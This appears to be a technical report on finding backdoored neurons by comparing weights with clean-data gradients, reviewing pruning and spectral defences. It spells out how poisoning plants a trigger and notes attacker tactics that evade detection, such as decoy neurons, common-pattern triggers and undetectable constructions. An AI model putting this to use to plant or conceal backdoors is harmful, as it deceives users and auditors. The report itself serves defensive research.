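# Detecting Backdoored Neurons with Clean-Data Gradients and Spectral Analysis

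## Backdoors, neurons and the mathematics the methods use

A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker plants in a neural network and that appears only when the input contains a trigger, which is a pattern, phrase or transformation the attacker chooses. The network behaves normally on all other inputs, so ordinary testing does not reveal the backdoor. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) report in *Fine-Pruning* that several groups explored such attacks on deep networks at about the same time in 2017. Defences began to appear within a year.

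Some defences search the network for the neurons that carry the backdoor. The defender takes a small set of correctly labelled, trigger-free examples (clean data), calculates the directions in which training on them would move the network's weights, and looks for neurons whose weights do not fit these directions.

### How a backdoor gets in, and what the defender holds

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, with 5,000 training pictures in each. An attacker might want an image classifier trained on it to output "bird" for every picture that has a white square of 3×3 pixels in its bottom left corner. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2024) gives this kind of patch as the typical trigger of BadNets, one of the earliest backdoor attacks.

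The commonest way in is through the training data. The attacker stamps the square onto some pictures of cars, dogs and ships, relabels them "bird" and leaves the rest of the collection alone. Whoever trains on the collection then installs the backdoor without knowing it. Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, write the training problem as a sum of two aims, here in slightly simplified notation:

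$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big[\ell\big(f(x_n;\theta),y_n\big)+\ell\big(f(T(x_n);\theta),c\big)\Big]$$

$\theta$ stands for all the weights, $f$ for the network's output, $\ell$ for the loss (a number that grows as the answer gets worse), $T(x)$ for the picture $x$ with the patch added, and $c$ for the attacker's class. The first term trains the network to give the right answer on normal pictures, and the second trains it to answer "bird" on patched ones.

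The attacker needs to patch only a small share of the pictures. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) added 250 poisoned pictures to one CIFAR-10 class, with a single pixel or a small shape as the trigger. In their main results, the trained networks put between 74% and almost 100% of the triggered test pictures into the attacker's class.

An attacker who controls the model can also alter its weights. Liu and colleagues assume an outside contractor who runs the whole training procedure and may even set weights by hand. *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness* (Zheng, Tang and colleagues, 2022) describes attacks that select certain neurons, optimise a trigger that strongly activates them and then retrain the network. It also describes attacks that flip individual bits of the stored weights in a deployed model. Both kinds of attacker can exploit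 ready-made models, and Dunnett and colleagues cite an industry survey in which 48.1% of participants used weights from third parties.

The defender therefore often receives a finished model and never sees its training data. Most work on repairing backdoored models assumes the defender has the weights and a little clean data, but knows neither the trigger nor the attacker's target class. In *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, Wu and Wang (2021) used only 500 images, 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set.

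Training a backdoored model further on clean data does not always remove the backdoor. Liu and colleagues tried this on three networks. It removed the backdoor from a face recogniser, but the attack's success rate on triggered inputs fell only from 77% to 43.5% in a speech recogniser and from 99% to 92% in a traffic-sign detector. They attribute this to the neurons behind the backdoor being mostly inactive on clean inputs, so that clean training produces almost no gradient to change them and the defender has to find them another way.

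### A layer as a matrix with one row per neuron

A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. For a layer of $m$ neurons with $d$ inputs,

$$a=\phi(Wh+b),$$

where $h$ is the vector of inputs, $W$ a matrix with $m$ rows and $d$ columns, $b$ the vector of constants and $\phi$ the non-linear function, usually ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. Row $i$ of the matrix, $w_i$, holds the incoming weights of neuron $i$.

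Image networks consist largely of convolutional filters, small blocks of weights that slide across the input and compute the same weighted sum at every position. Listing a filter's weights in a fixed order gives a vector, and stacking the vectors of all the filters in a layer gives a matrix. In the AlexNet that Liu and colleagues used for speech, the last convolutional layer has 256 filters, each spanning 384 channels and 3×3 positions, so its matrix has 256 rows of 3,456 numbers. Flattening a filter doesn't change what it computes, because its output at any position is the product of its row and the patch of input beneath it, flattened in the same order.

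Conventions for measuring filters vary. Zheng and colleagues keep each filter as a small matrix of channels by positions and measure its largest singular value. They also fold in batch normalisation, a step that usually follows a convolution and rescales each filter's output by its own factor. Comparing raw rows without this factor can overstate or understate a filter's strength.

A backdoored neuron is a neuron or filter whose weights the backdoor altered and which helps make the backdoor work. In the running example, it might be a deep filter that responds strongly to the white square and pushes the final layer towards "bird". Pruning it means setting its weights or its output to zero. The search is smaller than the number of weights suggests, because a network has far fewer neurons than weights. Wu and Wang count 4,810 neurons and 11 million weights in ResNet-18, a common image network,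 and say this small number of neurons is why their method needs only modest amounts of data.

### Gradients, singular values and projections

Let $L$ be the average loss on the clean data. Its gradient with respect to a layer is the matrix

$$G=\frac{\partial L}{\partial W},\qquad G_{ij}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}}.$$

Each entry of the gradient $G$ gives the rate at which the loss rises as one weight increases. $G$ has the same shape as the weight matrix $W$, with one row per neuron, so the two can be compared row by row. For a single example in a fully connected layer, $G=e\,h^{\top}$, where $h$ is the layer's input and $e_i$ is the sensitivity of the loss to the weighted sum in neuron $i$. Every row of $G$ is then a multiple of $h$, so clean examples can move a neuron's weights only in certain directions.

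The singular value decomposition (SVD) breaks a matrix into a sum of simple patterns, ordered by strength:

$$G=\sum_{j=1}^{r}\sigma_j\,u_j v_j^{\top},\qquad \sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots\ge\sigma_r>0.$$

The vector $v_j$ is a direction in input space, $u_j$ gives how strongly each neuron contributes to the pattern, and the singular value $\sigma_j$ is the pattern's strength. The squared singular values add up to the sum of the squared entries of $G$, so they show how the gradient's size is divided among the directions.

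A truncated SVD keeps only the $k$ strongest patterns:

$$G_k=\sum_{j=1}^{k}\sigma_j\,u_j v_j^{\top}.$$

No other matrix of rank $k$ or less has a smaller sum of squared differences from $G$. A small $k$ is often enough. In *GradSentry*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that 16 directions captured nearly all of the gradient in a language model's output layer. The directions $v_1,\dots,v_k$ that account for most of a layer's clean gradients span what this report calls the clean-gradient subspace.

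Orthogonal projection splits a row into a part inside this subspace and a part at right angles to it. With $v_1,\dots,v_k$ as the columns of a matrix $V_k$, and with the row written as a column vector,

$$p_i=V_kV_k^{\top}w_i,\qquad r_i=w_i-p_i.$$

The projection $p_i$ is the point of the subspace nearest to the row, and the residual $r_i$ is what remains.

Suppose a toy layer has two neurons and three inputs. The first two inputs respond to ordinary features of a picture, and the third responds only to the white corner patch. If the clean gradients of the two neurons are $(3,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0)$, the singular values are 3 and 1, and the corresponding directions are the first and second inputs. With $k=2$, a neuron with weights $(2,1,0)$ has no residual, while one with weights $(2,1,4)$ has the residual $(0,0,4)$, which is its weight on the patch input. With $k=1$, the harmless neuron with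 weights $(2,1,0)$ also has a residual, of length 1, because the truncation removes the second direction even though it is present in the clean gradients.

### Turning a statistic into an outlier score

Suppose each row now has a single number $s_i$, such as the length of its residual. A row outlier score says how far this number lies from those of the other rows in the layer. The best-known version is the z-score,

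$$z_i=\frac{s_i-\mu}{\mathrm{sd}},$$

which counts how many standard deviations (sd) the row lies above or below the layer's mean $\mu$. Zheng and colleagues, for example, prune every filter whose statistic exceeds the mean of its layer by more than $u$ standard deviations, which is the same as asking for a z-score above $u$.

The weakness of the z-score is that outliers inflate the mean and the standard deviation against which it measures them. The median absolute deviation (MAD) avoids this by using medians throughout:

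$$\mathrm{MAD}=\mathrm{median}_i\,\big|s_i-\mathrm{median}(s)\big|.$$

The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median distance of the rows' values $s_i$ from their median, and a few extreme rows barely affect it. The corresponding score for row $i$ is $(s_i-\mathrm{median}(s))/(1.4826\cdot\mathrm{MAD})$, where the constant puts the MAD on the same scale as the standard deviation for normally distributed data.

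The z-score and the MAD-based score can differ greatly. Take seven rows with the values 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 8.0. The mean is 2.0 and the standard deviation about 2.45, so the last row has a z-score of only 2.4, which falls below a cut-off of 3. Among seven values, no z-score of this kind can exceed the square root of 6, about 2.45, however extreme the row. The median is 1.0 and the MAD 0.1, which gives the same row a score of about 47. Real layers have more rows, but several backdoored neurons in one layer can still raise the mean and standard deviation enough to keep their z-scores below the cut-off.

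### Measuring the backdoor itself

Two percentages describe how well an attack or a defence has worked. Clean accuracy is the share of trigger-free test inputs that the model classifies correctly. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants:

$$\mathrm{ASR}=\frac{\text{triggered inputs that receive class } c}{\text{all triggered inputs}}.$$

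Wu and Wang first remove the pictures that already belong to class $c$, since classifying a real bird as "bird" is not evidence of a backdoor. Their BadNets model had a clean accuracy of 93.7% and an ASR of 99.97%, so a user who checked only clean accuracy would have found nothing wrong. A successful repair won't necessarily bring the ASR to exactly zero, because even networks that Tran and colleagues trained on clean data put up to 8% of the triggered pictures into the attacker's class through ordinary error.

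Neither percentage says anything about individual neurons. For that, Zheng and colleagues introduced the trigger-activated change (TAC), which measures how much a neuron's output moves when the trigger appears:

$$\mathrm{TAC}_i=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\big\|F_i(x)-F_i(T(x))\big\|_2.$$

$F_i(x)$ is the output of neuron or filter $i$ for the picture $x$, and $D$ is a set of test pictures. One runs each picture through the network once without the patch and once with it, then averages the differences in output. Iwahana and colleagues use a signed version, $F_i(T(x))-F_i(x)$, averaged over the pictures. The sign distinguishes neurons that the trigger excites from neurons it suppresses, whereas the original formula gives both a positive value.

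The formula contains $T(x)$, so computing TAC requires the trigger. A researcher who planted the backdoor has the trigger and can use TAC as ground truth for a detection method. A defender does not have it, and Zheng and colleagues state that TAC cannot serve as a defence. Dunnett and colleagues point out that most filters react to the trigger at least slightly, so calling a neuron "backdoored" always requires choosing a cut-off.

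### Three different questions

Published defences address at least three different problems. Some try to identify poisoned training examples, some try to determine whether a given model has a backdoor, and some try to find the neurons that carry it. Success at one of these is easily mistaken for success at another.

Spectral Signatures, the method of Tran and colleagues, looks for poisoned examples. The user trains a network on the suspect data and then, class by class, collects the vector $R(x)$ that a late layer produces for each training picture. After subtracting the class average $\bar R$, the method finds the strongest singular direction $v$ of the collection and gives each picture the score

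$$\tau(x)=\big((R(x)-\bar R)\cdot v\big)^2.$$

It discards the highest-scoring pictures in every class, removing 1.5 times the assumed maximum number of poisoned pictures, and the user then retrains the network from scratch. The method works because poisoned pictures form a small group far from the rest. Tran and colleagues prove that the two groups separate if the squared distance between their means is at least $6\sigma^2/\varepsilon$, where $\sigma^2$ bounds the variance within each group and $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned share. At 5% poisoning, that is 120 times the variance bound, a demanding condition that is sufficient but not necessary. In the hardest case of their main results, 57 of the 250 poisoned pictures remained after filtering, yet the retrained network classified only 2% of triggered pictures as the target class, compared with 1.2% for a network trained without poisoned pictures.

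GradSentry takes up the same question for the fine-tuning of language models. For each training example Zhao and colleagues compute the gradient of the output layer, take a sample of its rows and columns, and find the 16 largest singular values. They divide these by their sum to get shares $p_1,\dots,p_{16}$ and compute the normalised entropy

$$\bar H=-\frac{1}{\log 16}\sum_{j=1}^{16}p_j\log p_j,$$

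which is near 0 when one direction dominates and near 1 when the gradient spreads evenly. Poisoned examples tend to score higher. In their view this is because such examples must teach the normal task and the link to the trigger at once.

On the language model Llama-2-7B, with four question-answering datasets and four attacks, GradSentry caught every poisoned example, but the share of clean examples among those it discarded varied. On WebQA, the hardest dataset, the reported F1 scores imply that more than 40% of the discarded examples were clean. Zhao and colleagues also state the limit that matters most here, which is that the method needs the training data and does not apply when only the finished model is available. GradSentry uses gradients and a truncated SVD to score examples, not neurons.

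Detecting a backdoor means judging the model as a whole, and part of Iwahana and colleagues' method helps with this. For each class, they compute the smallest shift in the network's last internal representation that would send every clean example to that class. A class with an unusually small shift is suspect, because backdoor training moves its boundary closer to the clean data. The result can suggest, for example, that "bird" is the attacker's target class, but it doesn't identify which neurons are involved.

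The earliest methods for finding backdoored neurons used pruning. Fine-Pruning, by Liu and colleagues, runs clean data through the network and records the average activation of each neuron in the last convolutional layer. It then prunes these neurons, starting with the least active, until accuracy on clean data falls below a set level. Finally, it briefly fine-tunes the pruned network on the clean data, which restores lost accuracy and can weaken what is left of the backdoor.

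Adversarial Neuron Pruning, by Wu and Wang, rescales the weights and biases of all neurons by small amounts chosen to raise the loss on clean data as much as possible. Under this perturbation, backdoored networks fail sooner than clean ones and increasingly predict the attacker's class. The method then learns a mask value for each neuron that keeps the loss low both with and without the perturbation, and prunes the neurons with small mask values.

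Wu and Wang tested both methods against the same six attacks, using the same 500 pictures. Their method lowered the ASR by 96 percentage points on average, and Fine-Pruning lowered it by 76. Against one attack, which blends a pattern into the whole picture, Fine-Pruning left an ASR of 65%. Liu and colleagues had already found a weakness in relying on dormant neurons to locate a backdoor. Their "pruning-aware" attacker prunes the dormant neurons first, trains the backdoor into the remaining ones, and then puts the dormant neurons back as decoys. In the face recogniser, pruning alone then removed the backdoor only after clean accuracy had dropped below 23%, although pruning with further training still worked.

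Dunnett and colleagues compared sixteen methods of removing backdoors in 122,236 experiments and found that most of the newer ones did not substantially improve on two influential early ones. Iwahana and colleagues attribute this partly to the neuron scores, which often agree poorly with TAC.

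## How weights are compared with clean-data gradients

Gradient descent can move a neuron's weights only along the inputs that reach the neuron during training. If some of those inputs carried a trigger, the finished weights may contain a component that clean inputs do not explain. Comparing the weights with clean-data gradients is meant to isolate this component even when the trigger is unknown.

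### What training leaves in a row

For a single example, the gradient of a fully connected layer is $e\,h^{\top}$, because a small increase in the weight $W_{ij}$ changes neuron $i$'s weighted sum in proportion to $h_j$ and the loss in proportion to $e_ih_j$. The sensitivity $e_i$ is the neuron's error. For $N$ examples, the gradient is the average

$$G=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}e_n h_n^{\top}.$$

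Row $i$ of $G$ is a sum of the inputs $h_1,\dots,h_N$ weighted by the errors of neuron $i$, so all rows combine the same inputs but with different weights. *Spectral Introspection Identifies Group Training Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks for Neuroimaging* (Baker, Calhoun and Plis, 2024) writes the same formula as a product of two matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for its errors, and tracks the singular values of the product through training.

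At every step, gradient descent subtracts a small multiple $\eta$ of the current gradient. Adding up the steps gives

$$W_{\text{end}}=W_{\text{start}}-\eta\sum_t G_t .$$

A trained row is therefore its starting value plus a combination of inputs that the layer received along the way. If the training data were poisoned, the sum has a part $C$ from clean examples and a part $B$ from triggered ones:

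$$W_{\text{end}}=W_{\text{start}}+C+B.$$

*Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (2026) models the internal features of a triggered picture as those of the clean picture plus a shift $\delta$ caused by the trigger. With $h_n+\delta$ in place of $h_n$, and with the averaging constants absorbed into $\eta$, the triggered part becomes

$$B=-\eta\sum_{n}e_n h_n^{\top}-\eta\Big(\sum_{n}e_n\Big)\delta^{\top},$$

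where the sums run over all triggered examples at all steps. The first term uses ordinary inputs, although with the attacker's labels. The second contains the trigger. If the shift is roughly the same for every picture, this term has rank one, and row $i$ receives $\delta$ multiplied by the total error that triggered examples produced in neuron $i$. Neurons that the triggered examples pushed hard and consistently in one direction end up with the largest share of $\delta$.

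Before training, the ten-class "bird" classifier gives each class a probability of about 0.1. For a patched car labeled "bird", the usual cross-entropy loss produces an error of −0.9 in the "bird" row of the final layer and 0.1 in each of the other nine rows. One step therefore adds $0.9\,\eta(h+\delta)$ to the "bird" row and subtracts $0.1\,\eta(h+\delta)$ from each of the others. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* uses the same reasoning to explain why the weights of the target class look abnormal in backdoored models. Earlier work had used a high average weight as the clue but had studied only a few attacks and architectures.

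There is some direct evidence that a backdoor adds a low-rank component. *ProjLens* (2026) examines projectors, the layers that pass image features to a language model. It subtracts the weights of a clean projector from those of a backdoored one and decomposes the difference by SVD. The backdoor depended on a few directions, and removing the strongest of them often disabled it. This comparison requires a clean version of the model, which most defenders do not have.

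Projection is a substitute for the twin. Let $P$ be the matrix that projects a row onto the clean-gradient subspace, and $I$ the identity matrix. The residuals of all the rows are then

$$W_{\text{end}}(I-P)=W_{\text{start}}(I-P)+C(I-P)+B(I-P).$$

Ideally, clean training has moved the rows only within the subspace, so the middle term is close to zero. The ordinary inputs in $B$ also disappear, leaving the starting weights plus the part of $\delta$ outside the subspace.

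### The same relation for a whole network

The sum over training steps includes the starting weights and gradients from every stage of training, but a defender can compute gradients only at the finished weights. Under strict assumptions, a theorem by Lyu and Li and by Ji and Telgarsky removes both the starting weights and the need for gradients from earlier stages. *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks* (Haim, Yehudai and colleagues, 2022) uses this theorem to recover training pictures from a model's weights.

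Let $\Phi(\theta;x)$ be the output of a two-class network, with labels $y=\pm1$, so that $y\,\Phi$ is positive when the answer is right. As training continues, the weights grow without limit, but their direction $\theta/\|\theta\|$ settles down. The limiting direction is a Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) point of the problem

$$\min_\theta\ \tfrac12\|\theta\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_n\Phi(\theta;x_n)\ge 1\ \text{ for every training example } n,$$

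which asks for the smallest weights that classify every example with a margin of at least 1. A KKT point satisfies the standard first-order conditions for an optimum under such constraints. One of them, the stationarity condition, is

$$\tilde\theta=\sum_n\lambda_n\,y_n\,\nabla_\theta\Phi(\tilde\theta;x_n),\qquad \lambda_n\ge0 .$$

The limiting weights $\tilde\theta$ are thus a linear combination of per-example gradients, all taken at $\tilde\theta$. The starting weights do not appear in the sum because their size stays fixed while the total weights grow. For a single fully connected layer, each gradient is again an outer product of sensitivities and inputs, so every row of the layer lies in the span of the layer's inputs, as computed by the finished network. In a backdoored network, the sum also includes gradients from the poisoned examples, and only those gradients can contain the trigger.

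The result depends on strict assumptions. The network must use ReLU and be homogeneous, meaning that multiplying all its weights by $\alpha$ multiplies its output by a fixed power of $\alpha$. This excludes skip connections, which carry a signal past one or more layers, and bias terms beyond the first layer. Training must minimise the logistic loss by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. At some point in training, the network must classify every training example correctly, which in a poisoned set includes classifying the patched cars as "bird". Even then, the result holds only in the limit of infinite training. *Deconstructing Data Reconstruction* (Buzaglo, Haim and colleagues, 2023) uses a version for several classes, which replaces $\Phi$ with the difference between the output for the correct class and the highest output for any other class.

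Vardi (2022), in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*, reviews the limits of such results. A KKT point need not even be a local optimum of the margin problem. Convergence can also be extremely slow. For a linear classifier, the distance from the limit shrinks in proportion to $1/\log T$ after $T$ steps, so halving it means squaring the number of steps, for example from 10,000 to 100 million. In some simple linear networks, the scale of the starting weights still affected the solution when the loss had fallen to $10^{-10}$. As of 2022, theorists did not understand the behaviour of networks with skip connections well. These networks include the ResNets that backdoor researchers commonly use as test models.

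Weight decay, a common training option that continually shrinks the weights, leads to a similar relation by a shorter route. It adds $\tfrac{\beta}{2}\|\theta\|^2$ to the average training loss. If training reaches a point where the total gradient is zero, every layer satisfies

$$W=-\frac{1}{\beta}\,G_{\text{train}},$$

where $G_{\text{train}}$ is the gradient of the average loss on the training set. Buzaglo and colleagues derive this for general losses. The argument needs neither homogeneity nor infinite time, but it does need exact convergence, which practical training only approaches. It also shows why the defender's data must be clean. A poisoned $G_{\text{train}}$ contains the trigger direction, so projecting onto its full row space would explain every weight, including the backdoor.

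Experiments suggest that at least some real networks roughly follow these equations. Haim and colleagues trained small fully connected networks on 500 CIFAR-10 pictures for a million passes through the data, then searched for pictures and coefficients that satisfy the stationarity condition. Many of the resulting pictures closely resembled training examples, which would be hard to explain if the weights did not roughly obey the condition. Very small starting weights improved the results considerably, as did longer training. Buzaglo and colleagues extended the method to a network trained on 5,000 pictures and, with weight decay, to a convolutional network.

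*ImpMIA* (Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues, 2026) provides a test closer to ordinary practice, in which the goal is to identify a model's training examples. The researchers took a ResNet-18 trained on 25,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, computed a gradient for each of 80,000 candidate pictures, and fitted coefficients so that the weighted sum of the gradients matched the model's weights. Training pictures should receive larger coefficients. At a threshold strict enough to exclude all other pictures, the method identified 1.41% of the training pictures, compared with 0.17% for the best competing method. Averaged over all thresholds, however, it did no better than ranking pictures by gradient size. The relation between weights and gradients therefore holds well enough to identify some training examples in a realistic network, but it is far from exact.

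In the theorem, only examples exactly on the margin have $\lambda_n>0$, so most training pictures may contribute nothing to the limiting weights, and a defender's clean pictures are unlikely to be the ones that contribute. When Golbari and colleagues reduced the share of training pictures in the candidate pool from 100% to 10% in the same experiments, the proportion identified without a false alarm fell from 2.26% to 0.94%. They didn't test smaller shares, although Wu and Wang's defender holds only 1%. Detecting a backdoor only requires covering the directions that clean training used, not matching individual examples. This may be easier, but it isn't clear from the experiments whether it is.

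### The procedure

The derivation suggests the following steps for each layer.

1. Keep the model's weights fixed, run the clean data through it and collect the gradients of the loss with respect to the layer, flattening convolutional filters into rows. The result is $G$.
2. Compute the truncated SVD of $G$ and keep the first $k$ right singular vectors $v_1,\dots,v_k$, which are its directions in input space, as the columns of a matrix $V_k$.
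3. Form the projection $P=V_kV_k^{\top}$.
4. Compute the residuals $R=W(I-P)$, with one row $r_i$ per neuron.
5. Give each row the statistic $s_i=\|r_i\|$, or the relative version $s_i=\|r_i\|/\|w_i\|$.

A row outlier score then compares each $s_i$ with those of the other rows in the layer.

The formulas do not show whether the first step averages the gradients over all clean examples or stacks them. Averaging loses information because it gives a matrix with no more rows than the layer has neurons, and contributions from different examples can cancel. The loss is severe in the output layer of a ten-class network, where the ten errors for each example add up to zero, so the averaged gradient has rank at most 9, however many examples the defender has. Stacking the gradients of individual examples on top of one another avoids this loss. The stacked matrix has the same number of columns as $W$,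 so the remaining steps do not change.

The raw residual length measures how much unexplained weight a neuron has. The relative version divides this by the length of the row, which gives the sine of the angle between the row and the subspace. Multiplying a row by a constant changes the raw length but not the relative one, so only the raw version depends on the rescaling by batch normalisation.

Baker and colleagues state that the number of operations in an SVD is proportional to the longer side of the matrix times the square of the shorter. For the speech recogniser's layer of 256 filters with 3,456 weights each, one averaged gradient takes about 230 million operations, which is little work for an ordinary computer. Stacking takes more computation, but the defender can add the gradients in batches.

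### Six neurons and four inputs

Suppose a layer has four inputs and six neurons, and the sixth neuron carries the backdoor. Suppose also that the singular directions of $G$ coincide with the input axes, with singular values 10, 6, 0.2 and 0. The first two inputs respond to ordinary features of pictures. The third responds to the white square in the corner, and its singular value is small but not zero because a few clean pictures have a bright corner. The fourth has no effect on clean training, so its weights keep their random initial values.

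| Row | Weights | Residual, $k=2$ | Relative residual, $k=2$ | Residual, $k=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 4, 0, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.5 |
| 2 | (4, 3, 0, 0.4) | 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.4 |
| 3 | (2, 5, 0, 0.6) | 0.6 | 0.11 | 0.6 |
| 4 | (5, 2, 0, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.5 |
| 5 | (1, 4, 0, 0.3) | 0.3 | 0.07 | 0.3 |
| 6 | (2, 1, 3, 0) | 3.0 | 0.80 | 0 |

With $k=2$, the projection removes the first two entries of each row. The backdoored row keeps its weight of 3 on the patch input, five times the largest residual among the other rows. Comparing the total lengths of the rows would not reveal the backdoor, because the backdoored row is the shortest of the six, at 3.7 compared with 4.1 to 5.4 for the others.

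With $k=3$, the projection also removes the patch input. The backdoored row's residual falls to 0, the smallest in the layer, so a search for large residuals would pick row 3 instead, even though the model and the clean data are unchanged. The third direction accounts for only 0.03% of the sum of squared singular values, but the projection removes all $k$ directions completely, however weak they are. The choice of $k$ is therefore a major question.

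### Where the argument is weak

In the example, the harmless rows have almost no unexplained weight. In a real layer, the starting weights alone can leave a large amount, especially if clean data are scarce. With $m$ examples, the gradients of a fully connected layer have a rank of at most $m$, because each example supplies a single input vector. A randomly oriented row with $d$ entries has on average a fraction $k/d$ of its squared length inside any fixed subspace of $k$ dimensions. With 50 examples and 512 inputs, it keeps about

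$$\sqrt{1-\tfrac{50}{512}}\approx 0.95$$

of its length as residual. Even 500 examples would leave about 15%. Convolutional layers fare better, since a filter that visits a 4×4 grid of positions sees 16 patches in every picture, and 50 pictures can then supply up to 800 directions if the defender keeps the patches separate.

The outlier score compares rows with each other, so it can still work when every row has a large residual. The common He initialisation draws weights at random with variance $2/d$, giving every row a length of about 1.41. With 512 inputs and a 50-dimensional subspace, the starting residuals average 1.34, with a standard deviation of only 0.04. Adding a backdoor component of length 0.5 at right angles to a residual of average size increases it to $\sqrt{1.34^2+0.5^2}\approx1.43$, which is about two standard deviations above the average and easy to overlook. A component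 of length 1 increases it to about 1.67, more than seven standard deviations above. Random starting weights therefore hide weak backdoors more than strong ones. In a trained network, rows also differ for harmless reasons, so the real spread is probably wider.

Long training with weight decay can erase much of the starting weights. Golbari and colleagues trained for about 100,000 steps with a learning rate of 0.1 and a decay of $10^{-4}$. At a constant learning rate and without momentum, these settings would shrink the starting weights to 37% of their original size, and the momentum the team used would shrink them much further. But when an attacker adds a backdoor in a short fine-tuning run, nearly all of the earlier weights survive, so subtracting them would help if the defender has a trusted copy. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) also treats the starting weights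 as a nuisance, and it cites an earlier method, Watch the Weights, whose results varied a lot between models without the subtraction.

Hidden layers pose a separate problem because their input features change as earlier layers learn. An update from early in training lies along the features the layer received at that time, and the finished network may no longer produce similar ones. In that case, the clean part $C$ leaves a residual unrelated to any trigger. The stationarity condition avoids this problem because it uses gradients at the final weights, but only for a network close to the theoretical limit. Feature drift should matter least in the first layer, whose input images stay the same, and in models whose backdoor came from brief fine-tuning.

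The gradients are also less reliable by the end of training. If the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.999, the error for that class is 0.001, but if it gives a probability of 0.5, the error is 0.5. The second picture's error is 500 times as large, so it contributes about 250,000 times as much to the squared singular values. A few difficult pictures can therefore determine the whole subspace, while directions that most clean pictures use drop out of the truncated SVD. Baker and colleagues observed that singular values generally shrink during training, and they caution that the smallest are close to the limits of the computer's numerical precision, so differences among them may be noise.

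Gradients of the margin reduce this imbalance. They measure how the weights affect the difference between the correct class's score and the highest score among the other classes, and leave out the factor that makes the loss gradient vanish for confident answers. Golbari and colleagues use them to fit their coefficients. Using them for backdoor detection only requires replacing the loss gradient in the first step. Weight decay also keeps the training gradient from vanishing entirely. At convergence, this gradient equals $-\beta W$, which is only one ten-thousandth the size of the weights when $\beta=10^{-4}$.

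Contaminated data can have the opposite effect. Suppose the clean set includes one image of a patched car, labeled correctly. The backdoored model classifies it as a bird with high confidence, so its loss is large and its gradient may dominate all the others. The trigger direction would then be among the first that the SVD selects, and the projection would remove the component the defender is looking for.

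A more basic objection is that the trigger may already lie inside the clean subspace. Many ordinary photographs have a white corner, and a trigger made from a common object or word is even harder to detect. If the shift $\delta$ forms an angle of 30 degrees with the subspace, only half of its length remains in the residual, and if it lies entirely inside, nothing remains. Overlap may be especially likely in late layers, because by then the network may represent the patched car with features that real birds also produce.

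*Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) computes a backdoor direction in language models from the difference between average activations on triggered and ordinary samples. This direction overlaps with the directions the model uses to refuse harmful requests, so simply deleting it from the weights impaired the model's ability to refuse. The finding concerns activations and one kind of behaviour, but it contradicts the assumption that a backdoor has its own separate directions.

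An attacker who knows the method could choose a common pattern as the trigger, but *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* cites a theoretical result that the unavoidable loss in clean performance grows with the density of clean data around the trigger. An attacker who sets the weights directly faces fewer restrictions, because the argument from gradient descent no longer applies. The paper also cites a construction for one class of deep networks in which even an auditor with access to all the weights and unlimited computing power cannot detect the backdoor.

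Even if the component lies outside the subspace, it may not single out a row. *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense* (2024) describes "hybrid" filters that serve both the backdoor and the normal task, so pruning them harms both. In the six-row example, a row $(20,15,3,0)$ for such a filter would have the same raw residual as the backdoored neuron, 3.0, but its relative residual would be only 0.12, barely above the harmless third row's 0.11. The relative residual would therefore miss a filter that the raw residual would reveal. A backdoor can also spread across many neurons, each with a modest component. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* interprets the mechanism it studied as shallow and redundant, and reports that editing the weights in which a statistic had found the trigger did not remove it. Finding suspicious rows may therefore be easier than repairing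 the model by pruning them.

### Published parts and the missing measurement

The procedure combines published parts, but no published method appears to carry out all five steps and then score the rows. Its overall detection rate is unknown. Experiments on training-data reconstruction support the premise that weights resemble sums of gradients, but none of them involved a backdoor.

Several methods are similar. *Mitigating Backdoors within Deep Neural Networks in Data-limited Configuration* (2023) scores each filter's suspiciousness using four heuristics, including its largest singular value and the size of its gradient on clean data, and prunes the filters with the highest scores. It uses the gradient's size but doesn't project the weights onto the gradient's directions. *Lightweight Spectral Subspace Filtering for Trojan-Resilient AI Inference Engines* (2026) derives outlier scores for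 neurons from an SVD, but it applies the SVD to differences between clean and triggered activations, so it needs samples that contain the attacker's triggers. The most similar method that uses projection is OrthoPurify, from *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026), which searches for suspicious directions in a weight update but does not rank neurons.

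A researcher who plants the backdoor could measure the detection rate by counting how many of the rows with the largest residuals are also among the neurons with the largest trigger-activated change (TAC). Iwahana and colleagues evaluate neuron detection with this kind of overlap. If 10 of a layer's 512 neurons carry the backdoor, selecting 10 rows at random would find only 0.2 of them on average. Running the same test on clean networks would show how often the procedure wrongly flags neurons. Repeating it with different values of $k$ and different numbers of clean examples would show which of the weak points matter most.

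## Weight size against importance on clean data

A defender can compare weights with clean-data gradients without working out any directions. Each filter gets one number for the size of its weights and another for how much it matters on clean data. A filter is suspicious if its weights are large but it matters little. In the "bird" example, the filter that detects the white square needs substantial weights to make the model classify a car as a bird, but removing it would hardly affect how the model classifies ordinary photographs.

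The size of a filter's weights is easy to measure, but its importance is harder to define. Two methods from 2023 and 2024 estimate importance from clean-data gradients, but a large gradient makes a filter more suspicious in one method and less suspicious in the other.

### A score for defenders with ten clean images

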